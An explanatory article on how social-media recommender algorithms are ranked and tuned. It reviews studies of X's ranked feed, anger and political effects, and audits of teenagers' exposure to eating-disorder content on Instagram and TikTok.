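# Can platforms tune recommender algorithms to reduce harm and keep them useful?

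## How a feed is ranked, and how harm and usefulness are measured

A recommender algorithm is a program that chooses and orders the items a person sees on an online service, such as posts on Facebook or X, videos on YouTube, or threads on Reddit. On social media, it usually produces a ranked feed, choosing and ordering posts by predicting how each user will respond to them. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) both switched to ranking in 2016, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

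Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Critics connect this practice with self-harm videos in teenagers' feeds, political hostility and lost sleep. Companies answer that feeds need sorting because people have far more posts available than they could ever read. Both claims can be true. A ranked feed contains many numbers that engineers can adjust, and their settings can change how much harmful material people see, even with the same users and posts. Engineers can test whether new settings reduce harm and keep the feed useful, but the answer depends a good deal on what they measure.

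### From a pool of posts to a screen

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and people with industry experience, divides building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses a quick method that takes little computation to search the remaining items, sometimes billions of them, for those with some chance of interesting the user. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one source from filling the screen.

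Meta says the Facebook feed works in broadly the same way. The system gathers recent posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, then runs thousands of signals about the user and the posts through more than 100 prediction models. Some models estimate whether the user will comment, share or keep watching. Others estimate whether a post is "problematic". Facebook demotes such posts by lowering their scores, so they stay up but fewer people see them. According to Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system*, the separate feed for Facebook groups applies demotions early and cuts the pool to about 200 posts before the final scoring.

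X published its working configuration on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of that code, describes how scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 reach the screen. Diversity rules adjust the scores after the main scoring step. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third keeps 43.75%, with later posts falling to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score.

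### The score

Stripped down, the score of a post for one user is

**score = sum of (weight × predicted response) − penalty × predicted harm**

Each predicted response is the probability that this user will take a certain action, such as liking the post. The ranking weight is the number that multiplies that probability. Predicted harm comes from a classifier, a model that estimates whether a post has some property, such as being toxic (abusive, or likely to drive people out of a discussion). The penalty sets how much that estimate counts.

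Take three invented posts competing for one place at the top of a feed:

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an insulting political post | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| B, a holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C, a friend's request for advice | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If likes have a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 10, with no penalty, post A (the insult) scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and post B (the photograph) scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so A ranks above B. Adding a penalty for harm can reverse this order. A loses 0.60 for each unit of penalty and B loses only 0.05, so B ranks above A once the penalty exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.36. Cutting the comment weight to 3 also reverses the order without including harm in the formula, since B then scores 0.23 and A scores 0.22.

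The two methods treat post C differently. A penalty of 0.4 hardly changes its score, which is 0.49, against 0.28 for B and 0.26 for A. Cutting the comment weight pushes both C and A below the photograph, because the formula now gives less credit to any post that people discuss. However, the weight cut needs no classifier, so it avoids errors such as flagging a plea for advice as abuse or missing an insult in a language the classifier handles badly.

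In practice, Cunningham and colleagues write, the formula is typically a weighted sum of this kind with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Moehring and colleagues explain that some companies instead assign values to past behaviours and train a neural network to predict the total value of showing a post. The choice of values then affects the ranking in much the same way as the choice of weights.

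In X's August configuration, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators −234. Copying a post's link had 40 times the weight of a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Each weight multiplies the probability that the viewer will take that action, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancels a 47% chance of a like. The formula doesn't count past likes or reports, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

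A penalty on predicted reports also differs from the harm-classifier penalty in the formula above. It lowers posts that the viewer is likely to object to, while the classifier penalty lowers posts with a certain property for every viewer. Someone who enjoys insulting posts will seldom report them, so a penalty on predicted reports changes that person's feed little.

The settings also change, so an audit of a feed describes only the settings in use that month. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each code release, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in early December. The penalty grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to a like, from about 86 times the like weight to about 79 times, because the like weight had risen to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts.

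### What a lower position does

Demotion reduces harm only if people pay less attention to posts further down. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested this with 585 American Reddit users and screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. Each participant saw three pages of ten posts and chose one to three posts on each page to read further. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions on the page.

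A post in positions 6 to 10 had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top. Only 4.6% of participants named position as one of their reasons for choosing a post. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was, which suggests that a high rank brings a post attention without making it more convincing. The study used static pages of ten posts with a two-minute limit. The gap is probably larger on a live feed, since a post ranked 300th may never appear.

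### Harm as exposure, as effect and as compulsion

Studies of feeds use "harm" to mean different things. The easiest to count is exposure, which is the number of posts of a given kind that a platform shows a user, or their share of the feed. Engineers can reduce it almost mechanically by raising the ranking penalty on posts that a classifier flags. But a measure of exposure is only as accurate as the classifier or human labels behind it, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that harassment classifiers often miss what users experience as harassment, because that experience depends heavily on who is writing to whom.

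A further step is to measure effects on the person, such as changes in mood, body image or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other one. Halving someone's exposure to hostile posts may not change any of these, since families, newspapers and other apps also affect people. In an internal Instagram study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being.

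Moehring and colleagues distinguish harmful content from harmful usage, in which no single item is objectionable but the total amount of use deprives the user of sleep or self-control. For example, a teenager might compulsively watch cooking videos for half the night. Penalizing predicted harm can't prevent this, because each video is harmless and accurately scored.

### Engagement, satisfaction and retention

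Usefulness, the benefit people get from a feed, can't be measured directly either. Companies get vast amounts of engagement data almost immediately. They can also survey people about their satisfaction with a single post ("was this worth your time?") or with the service as a whole, and track retention, meaning whether people are still coming back months later.

Engagement can differ from satisfaction because people act on impulse. Moehring and colleagues repeat an analogy in which a party guest who hopes to eat better finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host sees the empty bowl and refills it. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern on Facebook in 2018, saying that as posts approach the limit of what the rules allow, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree, arguing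 that creators learn which posts rank well and make more of them.

A ranking change can also raise engagement at first but reduce retention over time. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, mainly by switching off its penalties for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report from internal documents that these users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than other users after two years. If the experiment had ended after a month, Facebook would have concluded that the penalties reduced usage.

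Retention is a flawed measure of usefulness, though many in the industry lean towards it. People stay on a service they dislike because their friends or customers are there, and compulsive users have excellent retention. When the harm in question is compulsive use, time spent can't measure usefulness, because the same hours would count as both harm and benefit. Surveys avoid that problem, but few people answer them, small changes of wording move the results, and workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale.

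### The trade-off curve

A chart can show every possible setting of a platform's weights and penalties as a point, with harm on the horizontal axis and usefulness on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve connects the settings that give the most usefulness at each level of harm. A platform on the curve can reduce harm only by giving up some usefulness, while a platform below it can improve one without worsening the other.

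In the example above, whether reducing harm makes the feed less useful depends on how usefulness is measured. Putting post B at the top instead of post A raises expected likes from 0.10 to 0.20, lowers expected comments from 0.04 to 0.01 and removes most of the predicted harm. If a comment is worth more to users than about 3.3 likes, the swap makes the feed less useful to them, so there is a trade-off. If it is worth less, the swap reduces harm and makes the feed more useful, which means the platform was below the curve. Facebook's clickbait penalties likewise look like a trade-off when activity is measured over one month, and like an improvement without one when it is measured over two years.

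Large platforms are probably not yet on the long-run curve, even though they may run thousands of experiments a year and have every reason to take improvements that involve no trade-off. Most of these experiments last days or weeks and track short-run metrics. Finding the weights that maximise long-term retention would take many large, slow experiments, so companies can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how best to do it. A better classifier, or a new source of information such as survey answers, can also shift the curve itself, making trade-offs possible that weren't before.

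### Risk by setting, by user and by platform

Risk depends on a feed's settings when the same people on the same platform would see more harmful material under one set of ranking weights than under another. A company can change this part of the risk by tuning, but it is the hardest part for outsiders to isolate.

The effect of a ranking setting varies by user when it gives people different feeds, or when the same feed affects them differently. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. An average can hide these differences, so some engineers target something other than the average. Cunningham and colleagues mention work on YouTube's recommender that targeted the 5% of users with the most exposure to "unhealthy" content. Platform staff at the workshop disagreed about how common such differences are. Several said they often see large gaps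 between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users. Others had found that most ranking changes affect everyone by about the same proportion. Even then, the absolute effect is uneven, since a 10% cut removes ten posts from a feed that had a hundred bad ones and one from a feed that had ten.

Platforms differ in the posts they have available, who uses them, whether people follow accounts at all, and how they define harm. A toxic share of 3% on one service and 6% on another may reflect two classifiers with different thresholds, so comparisons within a platform, before and after a change, are usually more reliable than rankings of different platforms.

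### Kinds of evidence

The strongest evidence about a setting comes from randomized experiments inside the company. In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign users to the old or new ranking and compare the groups, typically for one or two weeks before a launch. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would explain is due to the change. In a holdout, the company keeps some users on the old design for months, often six to twelve, which reveals reversals like the one at Facebook. Moehring and colleagues warn that a holdout can make the new design look better than it is, because the old feed gets worse if engineers stop retraining its models. Neither method captures how creators respond, because creators write for the ranking that most of their audience has, and a test on a small share of users doesn't change that ranking.

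Outside researchers can also run randomized experiments without the company's cooperation, using a browser extension that reorders or hides posts as the page loads. Participants use their own accounts, and researchers can count what they see and survey them about their feelings and attitudes. But the extension can only rearrange or hide posts that the platform has already sent, and it works only in a web browser, while much scrolling happens in phone apps.

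Researchers run test accounts to see what a platform recommends in response to a known pattern of behaviour. For example, they might pose as a 13-year-old who lingers on dieting videos. By comparing two accounts that differ in one respect, they can see how that difference changes the recommendations. Test accounts can't show how many real 13-year-olds behave this way or how the feed affects them.

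In an observational audit, researchers record what real users see without changing anything. This is the best way to measure actual exposure, but it is poor at identifying the causes, since a user's feed reflects the user's own choices as well as the algorithm's. When the algorithm penalizes low quality, a low-quality post gets into the feed only if its predicted engagement is high enough to make up for the penalty. Low quality can therefore be correlated with high engagement among the posts people see, even if there is no such correlation in the full pool.

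Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations so that results from different scales can be compared. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If warmth towards a political party runs from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is one point, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months.

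Effects that small are hard to detect. A simple two-group comparison needs about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. With 500 per group, it is more likely than not to miss any effect smaller than about 0.12 SD. So a finding of "no significant effect" in a study of a thousand people is compatible with an effect as large as any that ranking normally has. An average effect of 0.05 SD could also come from a tiny shift in everyone, or from a shift of 0.5 SD in a tenth of users and none in the rest.

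## X: the ranked feed compared with the chronological feed

X lets each user choose between two feeds, so researchers can compare them for the same person on the same day. The default tab, "For You", is ranked. The other tab, "Following", was chronological when researchers collected the data for the studies below. By July 2026, Following also sorted posts by popularity unless the user switched it to "Recent", according to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026).

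For You reorders posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A difference between the ranked and chronological feeds could come from either change.

### Anger at the top of the feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023, five months before Twitter became X. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of the ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The participant then rated all of these posts, about 20 in total, in random order.

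For each post, readers reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also reported whether the author was attacking the opposing side and how the post made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed.

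| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

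Readers felt more of every emotion measured with the ranked feed than with the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because they thought a company testing for retention would end up with a pleasant feed. Since readers may misjudge the tone of political opponents, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the posts, and its labels showed the same general pattern.

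These effects are much larger than the effects of ranking changes on broad outcomes, which seldom exceed 0.05 SD, but most of them describe the posts, and the rest describe how a reader felt immediately after reading one. Someone who thinks worse of Republicans after an infuriating post may return to their usual opinion within hours.

The last two rows concern usefulness. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred its posts overall, and they liked its political posts less than the ones in the chronological feed. Showing fewer of those political posts may make the feed less useful if usefulness is measured by time spent. But if it is measured by what people say they want, Twitter could have changed how it ranked political posts to reduce harm without making the feed less useful.

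The sample was young and leaned Democratic. Democrats made up 56% of participants, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national election survey. The study also captured only the top ten posts at one moment.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less political hostility than the ranked feed.

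As a side effect, the simulated feed reduced hostility unevenly across targets. Nearly all of the reduction came from showing fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. For example, a Democrat would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats and roughly the usual proportion aimed at Republicans. The simulated feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the ranked feed.

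Hostile posts that the reader enjoys still get through, as they do with a penalty on predicted reports. The researchers tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile posts and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Ties are common with only three possible answers and about 20 posts. Swapping one tied post for another leaves the feed's total preference score unchanged, so the change made the feed no less useful by that measure.

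Nobody used either simulated feed, however, so the exercise can't show how time spent or retention would change. The pool of posts was also tiny, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of it. X has far more posts to choose from, possibly including civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

To find out whether the feed has more than a momentary effect on people, researchers need to assign it at random and follow them over time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the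 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who kept the same one. In the table, positive numbers on the political questions mean more conservative answers.

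| Outcome | Switching ranking on (SD) | Switching ranking off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement (self-reported use) | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
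| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching on the ranked feed are statistically significant, but none of the effects in the right-hand column are. About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Whether a move to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics. The concern here is that a default setting changed users' opinions without their asking, and it would be the same if the feed had moved people left. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

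The null result for switching off the ranked feed isn't due to a lack of data. About 3,800 participants started on the ranked feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one. For the combined political measure, the reported estimate and P value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD. If switching off fully reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would be around −0.12 SD, far outside that interval.

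The estimate for polarization is also precise enough to rule out an effect much above 0.04 SD from switching on the ranked feed. This is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranked posts made people feel worse about the other side, because they measured reactions to single posts, while this study measured a general attitude weeks later. Attitudes to parties change slowly, but affective polarization did shift when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down in X's ranked feed.

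The ranked feed, then, got people to use X more without making them measurably more or less satisfied with their lives.

### Why switching off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people follow. Some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. News organizations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Political activists supplied about 22% of posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

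People who switched to the ranked feed therefore saw more conservative activists, and some began following them. The share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to people who stayed on the chronological feed, with no significant change for liberal accounts. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they had already found, so their new feed still contained posts from those accounts.

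The most informative test compared what the chronological feed would show each group at the end. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people assigned to the ranked feed than for those assigned to the chronological feed. The groups had shown no such difference beforehand, so the ranked feed had changed what people would see if they switched back to the chronological one. This result is based on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end.

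Another explanation is that the two groups of users already differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out these traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. For example, people who chose the chronological feed may have a stronger wish to control what they see, and so might react differently to the same posts.

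If the follow-based explanation is right, a platform can't undo the effects of an old setting just by changing it. It would also have to address the follows users added under that setting, perhaps by asking users to review accounts they found through recommendations, or by giving those follows less weight. Neither idea was part of the experiment. Preventing the effect is probably easier, which makes the default feed especially important for new accounts. New users have chosen few accounts on their own, so recommended accounts would make up a larger share of their follows.

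Meta's 2020 experiment moved Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds and found no detectable change in political attitudes. But it tested only turning the ranked feed off, so it can't rule out that the feed had already changed users' attitudes and that the change persisted. A company that tests a new penalty on long-standing users faces the same difficulty, and could wrongly conclude that the old ranking had not affected them.

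Audits have a similar problem. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the chronological feed in their study already included accounts that people had found through the ranked one. The gap they measured may therefore understate the full influence of ranking.

### Replies and the values people say they hold

One possible cause of the anger in the ranked feed is the weight the ranking gives to replies. People reply to posts they can't stand as well as to friends and jokes, and a system that ranks posts by predicted replies promotes both kinds.

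Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for signs of this among 715 American users in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and the preservation of nature. An extension collected their ranked feed (For You) and their chronological feed, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

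They compared each person's ordering of the values with the feed's, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). The average correlation was 0.30 for all posts by followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the ranking favoured among those posts, the average was −0.15 overall, −0.23 among Democrats and −0.04 among Republicans. A replication also found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

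These correlations are weak, and a mismatch with someone's stated values isn't necessarily harmful, since a person who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime. But the result fits with *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), in which participants chose the values they wanted in their X feeds and the resulting order had no correlation with X's own.

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues examined how people interacted with posts. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Replies matched much less well, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would account for about two-thirds of the weighted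 total. Under the August 2026 weights, where a reply counts for ten likes, their share would still be about 42%.

Based on this, the researchers propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends their values, the system learns that such posts get replies, and it shows more of them, which leads to more arguments.

The study can't prove that the loop exists, because nobody changed the reply weight for a random group of users to see whether their feeds became calmer. The interactions also come from the 24 hours after the researchers collected the feeds, so they can't have caused the ranking and are at best a proxy for earlier habits. There were only 961 interactions from 149 people, and at 6.8%, only about 65 of them would be replies.

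The study's data are also consistent with a rival explanation. Posts that were popular across the whole platform tended to match Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a system that simply favoured popular posts could produce a gap between the parties even if no Democrat ever replied in anger. The analysis covers only posts from followed accounts, so it provides no evidence about recommended posts from strangers. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with a larger sample.

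Ranking by stated values might have the same side effect as ranking by stated preferences. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people care about seeing a diverse feed.

### What X changed in July 2026

All three studies describe a ranking that X has since changed. In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in a post he later deleted that X felt more aggressive than ever and that the algorithm encouraged the aggression. X's owner, Elon Musk, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the recommendation system needed rethinking, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

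On 13 July Bier announced "a small tweak" that would make X show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", meaning people they follow who also follow them back. In the statement, which Hutchinson (2026) reproduces in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, Bier said that this data had been "missing from the algo", so friends appeared less in replies, which felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". A news report quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* noted that he didn't explain how the data had gone missing.

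Some coverage, including MediaPost's *X* (2026), described this as fixing a glitch that may have filled feeds with accounts people don't follow. But Bier announced only a boost for mutuals and no new limit on strangers, whose posts would rank lower just because mutuals' posts ranked higher.

Bier, whom 404 Media by then described as X's former head of product, made a bigger claim in August, when the press reported on the study by Epstein and colleagues. He responded that the study's account of replies was "no longer true". He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that in July X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%. This is probably the change he had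 announced on 13 July, though he did not say so outright in either statement.

Suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 10% chance of getting a reply from the user, and a friend's post has a 2% chance. With a reply weight of 5, the stranger's post scores 0.50 from replies and the friend's scores 0.10. A boost that multiplies the friend's score by 15 raises it to 1.50, which puts the friend's post ahead. The boost doesn't change the stranger's score, so the feed may stay much the same for a user with few mutual follows. It also applies to ragebait posted by friends.

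Bier's admission is useful evidence about the past because someone with access to X's internal data said that the loop proposed by Epstein and colleagues was real and that the company knew about it. The evidence for the claimed improvement is much weaker. Bier's statement includes no definition of ragebait, no before-and-after figures, and no mention of a comparison group, and X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment.

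The only outside checks cover individual users' feeds, and they measure the share of items from followed accounts, not the amount of ragebait. In thezvi's April test, followed accounts supplied 27% of the For You feed. After the July change, they supplied 37% of the first 300 items. Jonathan Stray had found 16% in February, and two people he persuaded to run the same check found 5% and 11%. Twitter itself reported about 50% in 2023.

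The change seems to have had some effect, but these figures can't confirm a tenfold drop in ragebait. Posts from strangers fell from 73% of the feed in April to 63% in July, a relative drop of about 14%. Ragebait could have fallen much further only if it was heavily concentrated among the posts that disappeared, or if the remaining recommendations also became milder. Other adjustments between April and July could have contributed too.

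The effect on usefulness probably varies a good deal between users. Many users thezvi quoted were delighted to see their friends again. But some people who follow thousands of accounts said their feeds were almost entirely mutuals, and asked for a few strangers back. One suggested 90% mutuals and 10% everyone else.

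## Teenagers' feeds: how exposure to self-harm and eating-disorder content varies

The results of the experiments on X are averages across thousands of adults. Averages are less useful for studying posts about self-harm and disordered eating, because a feed that learns from behaviour may show more of these posts to the teenagers who are most vulnerable to them. Researchers therefore need to find out who sees the posts as well as how many there are.

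### Who sees it on Instagram

The most informative figures on real teenagers come from Meta. During the 2023–24 school year, the company asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then hand-sorted samples of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. Meta kept the study internal, but Reuters reviewed it and reported the results in October 2025. Deccan Chronicle published the full story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

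Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% among the other 926. That is about three times the share, and the gap is large in absolute terms too, at about seven extra posts in every hundred. The first group also saw about twice as much material that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering (27% against 13.6%).

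The eating-disorder category covers posts about disordered eating and negative body image, as well as posts that prominently display the chest, buttocks or thighs, or that judge body types. Instagram doesn't ban these posts. A good deal of ordinary swimwear and fitness content would probably qualify, so the 10.5% figure isn't the share of posts that encouraged disordered eating.

The exposure was also less concentrated than the ratio suggests. The 223 teenagers who reported frequent distress made up 19% of the sample and, if all the teenagers saw equally many posts, received about 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent posts. A limit that applied only to teenagers known to be vulnerable would therefore miss more than half of the exposure, though it might still cover at least half of the harm.

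Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the causal direction. Teenagers who already dislike their bodies may look for such posts or pause on them, which leads the algorithm to recommend more. The posts may also cause the dislike. Meta made this harder to establish by sorting teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, not by an earlier diagnosis. If the posts do make people feel worse, heavy exposure would have moved some teenagers into the vulnerable group.

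Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who read the study at Reuters' request, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from search. Her reading and self-selection could both be right, since a feed can respond to a teenager's real interest and still supply far more than the teenager would have looked for. Only an experiment that changed the ranking could show how much harmful content the ranking adds.

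In the same study, Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because Meta had built the tools to catch violations of its rules and had only recently begun work on a detector for this kind of post. This limits what tuning can do, because a ranking penalty acts only on posts that a classifier flags. If the 98.5% also held for eating-disorder-adjacent posts, removing all those the tools could detect would have lowered their share of the vulnerable group's feeds from 10.5% to about 10.3%.

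Even a better classifier would have to separate harmful posts from helpful ones, because filtering out all eating-disorder content would remove both. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating. They describe TikTok as a place where young people with eating disorders can find a community and feel less alone, but where the algorithm may also draw them into spirals of eating-disorder content.

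### What test accounts add

Test accounts avoid self-selection because the researchers decide what each account does. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts only scrolled in some sessions, while in others they scrolled, searched for harm-related keywords, and scrolled again. The researchers collected 36,971 videos and had a language model label a tenth of them.

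Between 35% and 56% of the videos found through search were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this share was 1.5 to 7.5 times as high as during passive scrolling. The 7.5-fold increase must have started from about 7% or less, because search never returned more than 56% harmful videos. For the Italian 19-year-old, 48.6% of videos were already harmful during passive scrolling, so search could add little to that share.

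The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. The model's labels agreed with those of native speakers at a kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Labelling errors distort low rates most. If 5% of a feed is harmful, and a model catches all of it but also flags one in ten harmless videos, the measured rate would be nearly 15%. Each combination also had only about 300 labelled videos, so chance alone could move the Italian figure by six points or more. Italy had the highest rate at every age, but the true gap may be smaller, because the model may be more likely to label an Italian video harmful than a similar Swedish one.

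The rise after a search was temporary, and other behaviour has a stronger effect on the feed. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on automating such audits, cites an analysis of TikTok data in which 30% to 50% of recommendations were personalised, and likes and follows had the most influence. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* test with more than 100 automated accounts found that watch time played a central role in recommendations.

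An audit's findings depend largely on its script, the list of actions the test account performs. An account that lingers on every dieting video measures how much harmful content the feed recommends when a user keeps showing interest. One that gives each video the same few seconds measures something closer to the starting point. Neither behaves like a typical teenager, so researchers need to know how many teenagers behave in each way to estimate real exposure. If 30% of the videos shown to lingering accounts are harmful, compared with 5% for indifferent ones, and 4% of teenagers linger, the average teenager's feed is 6% harmful videos. The 30% figure would be accurate for the script but five times the average, while the 6% figure would hide the higher exposure of the few teenagers who linger.

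Comparisons across platforms also depend on scripts. *Towards an Automated Framework* summarises a 2025 experiment by Eltaher and colleagues on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than older users' accounts. The opposite should have happened if the platforms' protections for teenagers had worked as intended. One possible reason is that platforms show new accounts whatever is popular with their declared age group, some of which is harmful. The result is for new accounts, while most teenagers' accounts have years of history.

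*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) uses a design that could reveal more about vulnerability. It analyses videos recommended to 396 test profiles on the same three platforms. The profiles combined gender and race with three types of user: an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a "struggling" 16-year-old. Comparing the two types of 16-year-old isolates how signs of distress affect recommendations. However, the original team collected the data in April and May 2023, before platforms introduced most of the limits they now apply to teenagers.

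*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the findings of earlier TikTok audits reproduce poorly and hold only for a short time. It also warns that scripted behaviour is often artificial and lacks the diversity of real users. An audit is most useful when researchers run the same script before and after a platform changes something, because any unrealistic behaviour is then the same in both runs.

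### Limits on repetition

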